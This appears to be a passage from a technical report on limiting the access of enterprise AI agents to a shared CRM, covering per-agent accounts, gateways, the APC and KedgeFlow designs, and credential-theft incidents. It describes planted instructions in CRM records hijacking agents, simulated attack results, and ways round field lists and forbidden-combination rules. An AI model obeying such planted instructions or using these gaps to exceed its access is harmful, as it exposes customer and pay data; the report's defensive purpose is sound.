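With ordinary OAuth, the two applications connect directly, and the identity provider has no record of the link. Cross App Access lets an administrator decide which applications may connect, and employees don't have to approve each link.

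The support clerk is allowed to see 13 fields, all in cases and contacts. If the agent uses her access, its answers can't include pay data, whatever she asks. This would solve the problem in the Copilot Studio test described earlier, where anyone who chatted with the agent could retrieve all the Salesforce data.

This works only if the clerk's identity reaches the CRM. An MCP server that signs in to the CRM with a shared account would undo the benefit.

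### Adoption of Cross App Access

MCP includes this method as an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable on 18 June 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes the grant as a statement that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), employees previously had to authorise each server separately and could connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

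Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic's Claude applications and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code were among the first clients, and the first servers included Asana, Figma and Linear. Atlassian described its support as a private beta. Okta lists more than 25 early adopters of Cross App Access, including Slack but not the CRM sold by Slack's owner, Salesforce. Okta also says that most connections still use fixed API keys or consent screens that administrators can't see. Okta sells the alternative, but its claim is consistent with survey findings on shared keys.

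A connector that uses MCP might not support the extension. Extensions are never active by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, and even MCP's basic authorization rules are optional.

Those basic rules can also let a token's access grow. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client should request only the scopes it needs, but if the server doesn't specify them, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. When a later call needs another scope, the client asks for a new token that covers that scope and all those it requested before. This avoids repeated approvals, but an agent that does many tasks in one session can end up with broad access for all of them.

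### When the user has too much access

An agent that acts for an employee inherits her permissions, including those she doesn't need. The Oso and Cyera study found that employees leave most of their permissions unused. But Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* presents this inheritance as a convenience, because users get access through "the IdP [identity provider] groups and roles they already have."

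Suppose the company's sales director can open 24 of the 30 fields, everything except cases. If she asks the lead-ranking agent about a lead that contains a planted instruction, and the agent uses her access, the attacker can reach all 24. If the agent used its own account, the attacker could reach only 6. Using the user's access is therefore safer than using a shared account, but it can expose more than a narrow account would.

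The company can get the benefit of both by limiting the agent to fields that the user may see and the agent needs. If U is the set of fields the user may open, agent i can then open only

U ∩ Nᵢ

For the sales director and the lead-ranking agent, this is the six lead fields. For the support clerk and the support-reply agent, it is the ten fields the agent needs, because the clerk is allowed to see all of them.

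Cross App Access provides only part of this limit. The identity provider can approve fewer scopes for one application than for another, but a single scope may cover both lead fields and pay fields. If all five agents run inside one application, the identity provider may also treat them as the same client.

A request can include a separate token that identifies the agent, but the IETF draft doesn't define how the identity provider should check that token or whether the grant should identify the agent. Okta's *Cross App Access* says tokens can carry information about both the person and the agent, but a buyer should still test whether the CRM's log records both.

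According to InfoQ (2026), the identity provider controls whether a user can connect a client to a server, and with what scopes, but doesn't inspect the calls that follow. An agent with permission to edit contacts could still make thousands of bad edits.

### Agents that run without a user

Token exchange requires a user for the agent to act for. Okta (2026), for example, describes the requesting application in Cross App Access as acting on behalf of an employee. However, the data-cleaning agent runs overnight, when nobody is signed in, and the lead-ranking agent might start whenever a stranger without a CRM account submits a web form.

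A company could partly get around this with a refresh token, which lets software obtain new tokens without another sign-in. The draft allows an identity provider to accept one in place of the employee's identity assertion. The data-cleaning agent could then run overnight with the access of the administrator who set it up, but this arrangement has the same drawbacks as maker credentials.

Unattended agents therefore need their own accounts with narrow access. In the example company, the support-reply, renewal-forecast and commission agents could act on behalf of the employees who use them, as long as the agents only answer questions. If the support-reply agent also answered customers' emails automatically, it would need its own account for that work.

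### Access for one task

Even a well-chosen account gives an agent the same access for every task. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes choosing an agent's permissions again each time it receives a task. The agent would get a permission only if it passed three checks:

- **Role:** the permission is within a fixed ceiling for the department the agent works for.
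- **Task:** a separate model reads the user's request and predicts that the task needs the permission. It has to be more confident to grant a risky permission, such as sending external email, than a low-risk one.
- **Combination:** the permission doesn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company.

For example, an engineering agent that has to summarise an internal web page would get permission only to read the company's internal pages, even though its ceiling allows twelve other tools. The agent takes no part in the decision, so it can't argue for more access. An attacker might still trick the model that reads the request, but the other two checks would limit what the attacker gained.

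Noyan hasn't yet tested this design. The paper contributes a dataset of 600 invented requests to a fictional company with six departments. One language-model call wrote the requests, and another listed which of 15 permissions each request needed. A human reviewer independently labelled 60 of them, then reviewed the disagreements. Measured against the corrected labels, the language model's lists omitted 4.4% of the permissions that tasks needed and included 0.2% of those they didn't. But the same person did both the labelling and the review, and the figures measure the dataset's quality, not how well the design stops attacks.

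Noyan first derived the ceilings from the fictional company's written policy, but they excluded 46 permissions that plausible requests needed. For instance, three departments had no permission to read email. Noyan then widened several ceilings and clarified the policy, which reduced the number of missing permissions to 3. A real company that bases its agents' permissions on policy documents will probably block some legitimate work too, so it should test those permissions on realistic tasks first.

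The design is also less suited to the five-agent company than to a general assistant. It treats reading Salesforce as a single permission, so it couldn't separate lead fields from pay fields. The lead-ranking agent does only one job, and a narrow account already limits it to what that job requires. Noyan leaves out fully autonomous agents for simplicity but suggests giving each service identity its own ceiling.

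Another weakness is that the model predicts permissions from the first request, but an agent investigating a fault may discover only later that it has to read source code or run a program. The company must either let such tasks fail or grant broad access at the start.

### Narrower access when agents pass on work

When one agent passes a task to another, the second can use permissions that the first doesn't have. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a system called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC) to prevent this. APC describes a participant's access as

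S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions it may not take. When participant 1 passes work to participant 2, the access for that work becomes

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

After a handoff, the second agent can use only what both agents are allowed to use, and the prohibitions on both apply. Access therefore can't grow as agents hand off work.

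Suppose the data-cleaning agent asks the commission agent to check an account. The two agents share access to two account fields, so the commission agent can read only those two for this request, not the pay fields. The rule can also block useful work. The lead-ranking and commission agents share access to no fields, so neither could look anything up for the other.

APC also tracks what has happened during a session. An agent may have permission both to read confidential records and to send external email, but once it has done one, APC can block the other. Software outside the model enforces these rules, so a planted instruction can't switch them off. APC can also require human approval for high-impact actions and check whether an action fits the declared task.

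#### Results on simulated attacks

Muruaga tested APC on published sets of simulated attacks. For one set, InjecAgent, Muruaga assumed that the model always obeyed the attacker, so every attack succeeded without APC. APC blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attacks meant to cause direct harm still succeeded. Those attacks needed only one action that the agent had permission to take.

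A second set, AgentDojo, covers office work, banking, travel and Slack. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to imitate a model under the attacker's control. The shares of attacks that succeeded were:

| Type of attack | Without APC | With APC |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting or destroying | 38.6% | 4.0% |
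| Making unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Attacks succeeded despite APC in 18 of 609 combinations of a task and an attack. In 14 of those, the attack used the same type of action as the real task, such as creating a calendar event. This is a serious limitation for the data-cleaning agent, because a harmful edit to a contact and a helpful one are the same type of action.

The protection made agents less useful. In 949 combinations tested with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions, and by 13.9 points when APC refused every action that needed approval. Automatic refusal reduced completion most for banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0%.

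This protection also depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. The lists had only three to nine pairs for each setting, but somebody has to think of every pair that matters.

These results show that strict rules can stop a model that has already been hijacked, which is more useful than showing that a particular model resists a particular attack. But every test was synthetic, and Muruaga designed the more adaptive attacks. In a matched comparison on AgentDojo, an existing system called Progent also stopped all the attacks with a similar loss of usefulness, so APC isn't the only way to get this result.

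Both designs move trust to other software. Noyan assumes that an attacker can't compromise the model that reads requests, the service that issues credentials or the software that coordinates them. Muruaga assumes the same of the identity provider, the software that makes and enforces decisions, the approval service and the audit store.

APC also doesn't connect events in separate sessions. If a planted instruction reached the commission agent through an account record, no handoff would have taken place, and the agent would have its usual access.

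### What separate access costs

Each new account needs an owner, a credential that someone replaces regularly, and periodic checks of its permissions. Half the respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance survey estimated that credential work takes at least a day per agent. At that rate, a company with 100 agents could need several months of one person's time.

Licences can add to the cost. In a CRM where every program runs as a user, five agents need five user accounts, and the supplier may charge for them or limit their number. Okta's basic identity product for agents registers only those that support Cross App Access, so a company needs the fuller product to cover the rest.

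Some older systems accept only one integration account, so the company can't give each agent different permissions inside them. The connector has to enforce each agent's limits before it passes a call to such a system. The system's own log will still list every agent's calls under the same account.

### Moving agents one at a time

A company doesn't have to split a shared account all at once. For each agent, the administrator can:

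1. Create an account with the permissions on the map, and try it on realistic tasks in a test system.
2. Leave the agent on the shared account for a while, and record every call that the new account would have refused. Noyan recommends a similar observe-only stage. It should include a month-end or quarter-end if the agent has work to do then.
3. Decide whether each recorded call was legitimate, and correct the new permissions.
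4. Switch the agent to the new account and remove its access to the old credential.
5. Remove the permissions that only this agent used from the shared account.

When the last agent has moved, the administrator revokes the shared credential.

The table shows how the risk would fall as the example company moved its agents, with the same 5% yearly chance that an attacker compromises any one agent:

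| Agents with their own accounts | Fields on the shared account | Expected fields exposed in a year | Chance that an attacker can open pay fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 6.8 | 22.6% |
| Support reply | 24 | At most 5.0 | 18.5% |
| Support reply, lead ranking | 18 | At most 3.4 | 14.3% |
| Support reply, lead ranking, data cleaning | 10 | At most 2.4 | 9.8% |
| All five | – | At most 2.15 | 5% |

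The first two moves provide almost three-quarters of the reduction in expected exposure. The final split, between renewal forecast and commission, hardly changes expected exposure but halves the chance of exposing pay data. A company that cares mainly about pay data could move the commission agent first, which would lower that chance to 5%.

These gains depend on the fifth step in the list. If the administrator moved three agents but left all 30 fields on the shared account, expected exposure would be as high as 4.3 fields instead of 2.4.

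### What current guidance asks for

OWASP (2025) includes "Identity & Privilege Abuse" in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of major security risks for AI agents. Its example is leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, says an agent can't have true least privilege without its own managed identity. It also warns about manager agents that pass all their access to a worker agent with a narrow task, the problem APC's handoff rule addresses.

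The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They mostly ask questions, such as whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for one task, and how a company should issue and revoke the agent's keys.

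The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes the demonstration as planned. *Shaping the future of AI security*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the aim is a practical guide based on commercially available products.

Neither document is binding, because OWASP can't impose rules on companies and NIST's paper is a draft published for comment. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues judged the general approach of both sensible, but found that companies couldn't derive specific controls from them. They also noted that the United States had no federal law on AI identity. General privacy laws still apply to the customer records that agents read, and a customer or insurer can require separate agent identities in a contract.

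## Limiting and cutting off access at the connector

If an older system or licence costs rule out separate accounts, the five agents keep sharing one CRM account, and the connector has to limit what each agent can do with it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agent research and concludes that agents are safer when the surrounding system enforces explicit boundaries than when it relies on prompts alone.

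The connector can treat agents differently only if it can tell them apart, so each agent needs its own credential for the connector. The connector still presents the same credential to the CRM for all five agents.

### Limits for each agent

| Limit | A failure it stops | A failure it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate read and write connections | The lead-ranking agent edits an account | The lead-ranking agent reads pay fields |
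| Permitted fields and operations | The lead-ranking agent reads pay fields | The data-cleaning agent puts a wrong value in a field it may edit |
| Rules on combining connectors | The commission agent emails pay data | One agent plants an instruction in a record for another agent that has email |
| Fixed destinations | The support-reply agent emails cases to a stranger | A tampered connector secretly copies each email to someone else |
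| Limits on records per hour | An attacker copies the whole CRM in an afternoon | An attacker takes a few valuable records |
| Approval for bulk or irreversible changes | A faulty rule replaces the owner on 2,000 accounts | A series of bad edits stays below the threshold |

Separating reading from writing is usually the easiest of these. The administrator can move the four agents that only read data to a connection that blocks all edits. Read-only access was also the strongest defence against false records in the Oracle Poisoning experiment.

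A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a field added to the CRM later stays blocked until an administrator permits it. The connector also has to check the whole request, including its search conditions. If the lead-ranking agent can't read pay fields but can search for salespeople who earn over 80,000, it could work out each person's pay by repeating the search with different amounts.

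With a good list, the lead-ranking agent can open only its 6 fields, just as it could with its own account, but anyone who steals the CRM credential can still open all 30.

Some platforms let administrators set such limits centrally. Microsoft describes a control that turns off individual connector operations, such as sending email. It also recommends data policies that confine risky tools, such as direct web requests, to development environments.

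If an agent has to send email, the connector should look up the recipient in the case record and ignore any address the model supplies. This doesn't help if the connector is malicious. *How Secure Is Your MCP Gateway?* (Johnson, 2026) describes an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark. The connector had about 1,500 downloads a week when, in September 2025, somebody changed its email function to secretly copy an attacker on every message agents sent through it. A company could catch this by checking recipients again at its own mail server.

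An hourly limit should count records, because a limit on calls may barely restrict how much data an agent can read. One query in the Drift theft asked for up to 10,000 cases, so 100 such calls could return a million records. If the support-reply agent may read 100 contacts an hour, a thief who controls it needs 500 hours, or about three weeks, to copy 50,000 contacts. A limit of that size wouldn't protect a small set of records, such as the pay records of 60 salespeople, which the thief could copy within an hour.

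The limit can also trigger an alert. Without one, staff at WorkOS noticed their intruder only after the copying had ended.

Approval works only if the software can't make the change without it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action. An administrator can check for this by rejecting a harmless change and confirming that the CRM stays the same. The approval threshold should also apply to the day's total. Otherwise, an agent allowed to change 50 records at a time without approval could change 2,000 in 40 batches.

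### How a gateway keeps credentials away from agents

The company could build these limits into each connector, but many companies put them in a gateway, a service between agents and tools that checks, limits and records each call. The gateway often works with a credential broker, which stores the CRM credential, or obtains a temporary one, and releases it only to the gateway.

When a clerk asks about a complaint, the support-reply agent signs in to the gateway with its own credential and requests a case search. The gateway checks that this agent may search cases and hasn't reached its hourly limit. It gets the CRM credential from the broker, makes the call, removes any fields the agent may not see and returns the rest. It also logs the agent's name, which is missing from the CRM's log.

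The agent never holds a CRM credential, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal one, and nobody can copy one from its settings. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source product from Tuskira that works this way and checks every MCP call against a profile.

A gateway can't limit calls that go around it. If an old API key remains in one agent's settings, that agent can still call the CRM directly. The administrator should replace the old key when the gateway goes live and, if the CRM supports it, restrict access to calls from the gateway's network address.

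### KedgeFlow

A basic gateway checks whether an agent may edit contacts. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, propose a stricter design that checks whether somebody or something independent of the agent approved this exact edit. They want to prevent three failures:

- An agent gets approval for one action and then changes its target or details.
- Two tasks use the same approval at the same time.
- An agent gets no response, tries again and makes the change twice.

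Suppose the data-cleaning agent wants to correct a customer's phone number. In KedgeFlow, the request would go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the exact change, including the contact, the new number and the version of the record it expects to find.
2. A separate admission controller compares the proposal with the company's policy and any evidence the policy requires, such as a person's approval. It gives no weight to the agent's own statement that somebody approved the change.
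3. If the proposal passes, another component issues a signed grant for that change only. The grant is linked to an allowance that works once.
4. The agent sends the request and the grant to the gateway. The gateway checks that they match and marks the allowance as used in a record that all gateways share.
5. The gateway obtains a credential for the CRM, checks the current policy again and sends the change.
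6. The gateway records the result. If no response arrives, it records the outcome as unknown, and the allowance remains used.

Because of the sixth step, the agent can't retry after a timeout until a person or another program has checked whether the phone number changed.

He and Yu built a working version of the gateway, and it passed all 58 of their tests. In one set of tests, many clients tried to use the same allowances at once. They made 6,560 attempts on 82 allowances, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance. When 32 simultaneous calls presented the same grant to the gateway, only one change went through.

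One of the 58 tests contained 12 simulated attacks. The gateway refused requests with a forged approval, a different target or altered details. In another case, the target made the change but returned an error, and the gateway refused the agent's second attempt. One harmful action succeeded because the researchers had deliberately written a policy that allowed it. KedgeFlow can limit an agent to what the policy approved, but it can't correct a bad policy.

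These results depend on the strong assumptions that an attacker can't alter the trusted components, steal their credentials or reach the target by another route. They also depend on nobody restoring an old copy of the allowance record, which would make used allowances valid again. He and Yu ran the tests on one computer, with a simulated target and scripts in place of the hijacked agent. They didn't test a real CRM or a crash, or measure the system's speed.

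The design also checks each action separately. He and Yu give the example of a service that runs on three servers and needs two. Two agents could each get a reasonable approval to take a different server offline, which together would stop the service. The 2,000 mistaken owner changes could also get through if the policy approved each one separately.

KedgeFlow governs changes, so the example company would still need field lists to protect pay data from an agent that only reads. It could also add a lot of overhead to 12,000 contact corrections a night. It makes more sense for deletions, refunds and other changes that are rare and hard to reverse.

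### When attackers compromise the gateway

The main objection to gateways is that they put many credentials in one place. An attacker who breaks into a gateway may get access to every system behind it, and if the gateway stops working, so do all the agents.

Like a shared connector, Airbyte's cloud service moves data between companies' systems and stores the credentials for them. *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026) reports that an attacker exploited two weaknesses in the service's public interfaces on 16–17 November and got access to some customers' credentials. Airbyte took the whole cloud service offline. Most data transfers were running again by 20 November, but some OAuth connectors and the MCP service were still unavailable in early December.

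Attackers have also repeatedly targeted LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway for language models that can control access to MCP tools as well. In spring 2026 they exploited a flaw in it within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. The flaw could let them read and change the gateway's database and access the credentials it managed. That September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no sign-in.

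A more damaging attack began with a mistake at LiteLLM itself. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the sequence:

- **27 May:** An employee accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running agents. The company removed the file and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but it missed this one.
- **10 October:** An attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no narrower limits.
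- **21 October:** The attacker used that access to publish a version of the gateway that stole credentials from the computers that ran it.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after publishing that version. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release by 26 October. The attack started on an agent platform rather than in a gateway, but as in the five-agent company, the cause was a shared service that held far more access than its agents needed.

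It was also the second time somebody had published malicious versions of LiteLLM that year. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that such releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

### Duplication, separate keys and shorter token life

A second gateway keeps the agents working when the first one crashes. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once only 0.01% of the time. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, such as a bad update, the beta-factor model described earlier gives about 0.11%, which is still much better than one gateway. But a second gateway also gives attackers another place to steal the credentials, because both gateways need them.

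Separate keys limit how much one break-in exposes. In November 2026 an attacker entered some backend systems at 1Password, which stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults, and copied names and email addresses (1Password, 2026). The vaults stayed secure because the company doesn't have the keys to open them. A gateway has to use the credentials itself, so it must hold the keys. But a company can run one broker for the CRM and another for its finance system, each with its own encryption key.

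The hosting service Smithery had the opposite arrangement. In 2025 a researcher found a flaw that exposed a single token with control over more than 3,000 hosted applications. Johnson reports that Smithery fixed the flaw within 48 hours and that there is no confirmed evidence of misuse. Johnson's employer sells a competing product, so his comparison of the two deserves some caution.

Shorter token lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential works. The attacker used LiteLLM's master key 136 days after it was published, so a key that expired after 30 days would have been useless by then. Since its incident, Airbyte has replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived, narrowly scoped ones. Short lifetimes help less against an attacker who controls the broker and can keep requesting new tokens.

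For one shared CRM connection, a gateway is probably worth the risk, because the shared credential exists anyway and the gateway removes copies of it from the agents. The risk grows as the company adds credentials for email, files and payroll to the same gateway, and at some point a second gateway is the better choice.

### Changing a shared connection

An administrator who gives the shared account access to a pay field for the commission agent should treat this as a change to all five agents and decide which of them the connector should block from that field. If the connector keeps a list of permitted fields for each agent, the other four stay blocked by default. Otherwise, she needs all five owners to agree to the change.

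She can then try the change on a small scale, for example by setting up a second connection with the new permission and moving only the commission agent to it, ideally through a month-end. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, because success in one class isn't evidence about another; a month of reading pay fields correctly, for instance, doesn't show that an agent can edit them correctly.

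A trial can miss rare faults. If the commission agent makes 500 calls without a fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. At 10,000 calls a month, that would be up to 60 faults. The trial is also a poor test for attacks, since there may not be any during those weeks.

Updates to the connector or gateway need similar care, and LiteLLM's history shows the risks of both installing them immediately and waiting too long. The malicious October release was available from the main Python package index for about two hours, so a company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided it. But attackers exploited the earlier database flaw within 36 hours, and waiting a week to install that fix would have left a company exposed. A reasonable compromise is to delay ordinary updates briefly and install security fixes faster.

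Temporary exceptions count as changes too. A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used tokens stolen from two engineers, one for each step. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

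### Stopping one agent or all of them

The company needs two ways to cut off access. If an attacker hijacks one agent, the administrator can disable that agent's credential at the gateway, and the other four keep working. If someone steals the CRM credential, disabling an agent's credential doesn't help, because the thief doesn't use the gateway. The administrator then has to revoke the CRM credential at the CRM, which stops all five agents.

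Neither method undoes what has already happened. He and Yu note that revocation can't recall a request the target has accepted, so staff should check the last edits made before the cut-off.

A planned rotation can avoid an outage if the CRM allows two valid credentials for one account. The administrator creates a new credential, moves the gateway to it, and then revokes the old one. In an emergency, she has to revoke the old one first. The company should rehearse both procedures, perhaps twice a year and at a quiet time. Anything that breaks unexpectedly probably contains an unrecorded copy of the credential. Finally, she should try the old credential to confirm that the CRM refuses it. This check would have exposed LiteLLM's mistake in May.

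The rehearsal should also show whether the right people can act at night. According to The Hacker News, an outside researcher reported LiteLLM's malicious release within half an hour of its publication, but the company didn't notice the report until almost an hour later. The copies in one registry stayed up nearly an hour longer than those in the main package index, because staff had to wake the people who had access. The administrator's emergency account also shouldn't depend on the gateway, or she may be unable to sign in when it fails.

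### An emergency at the five-agent company

Suppose the administrator learns at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday that somebody has stolen the shared CRM credential. She revokes it, and all five agents stop. Staff can still sign in to the CRM as themselves. A sensible order of return weighs how urgently people need each agent against the harm it could do if the thief has altered records:

| Order | Agent | What staff do meanwhile | Condition for its return |
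|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support reply | Clerks look up cases and write replies themselves | It only drafts replies, and a clerk sends each one |
| 2 | Lead ranking | Salespeople call the newest leads first | Staff have checked recent leads for planted instructions |
| 3 | Renewal forecast | Managers use Monday's forecast, marked with its date | Staff have compared accounts and deals with a backup |
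| 4 | Commission | Finance delays the calculation or does it by hand | Staff have checked the pay fields and account owners |
| 5 | Data cleaning | Employees keep a list of corrections | Staff have finished investigating and repairing the records |

The data-cleaning agent comes last because it can spread a false value or overwrite evidence, and the company can manage without it for a week. If payday were on Thursday, the commission agent would move up to second.

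Another reason to bring the agents back one at a time is to limit the load on the CRM. Jarmak warns that unrestricted retries add load just when a system has the least capacity. If all five agents tried to catch up on a morning's work at once, they could use up the CRM's hourly allowance and stop again. The administrator can prevent this by giving the data-cleaning agent a low limit and reserving part of the allowance for support.

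If the attacker had hijacked only the lead-ranking agent, the response would be much smaller. The administrator would disable that agent at the gateway, and salespeople would rank leads by hand. She might also pause the data-cleaning agent until someone had checked whether it had copied text from a planted record. The support-reply, renewal-forecast and commission agents could keep running.
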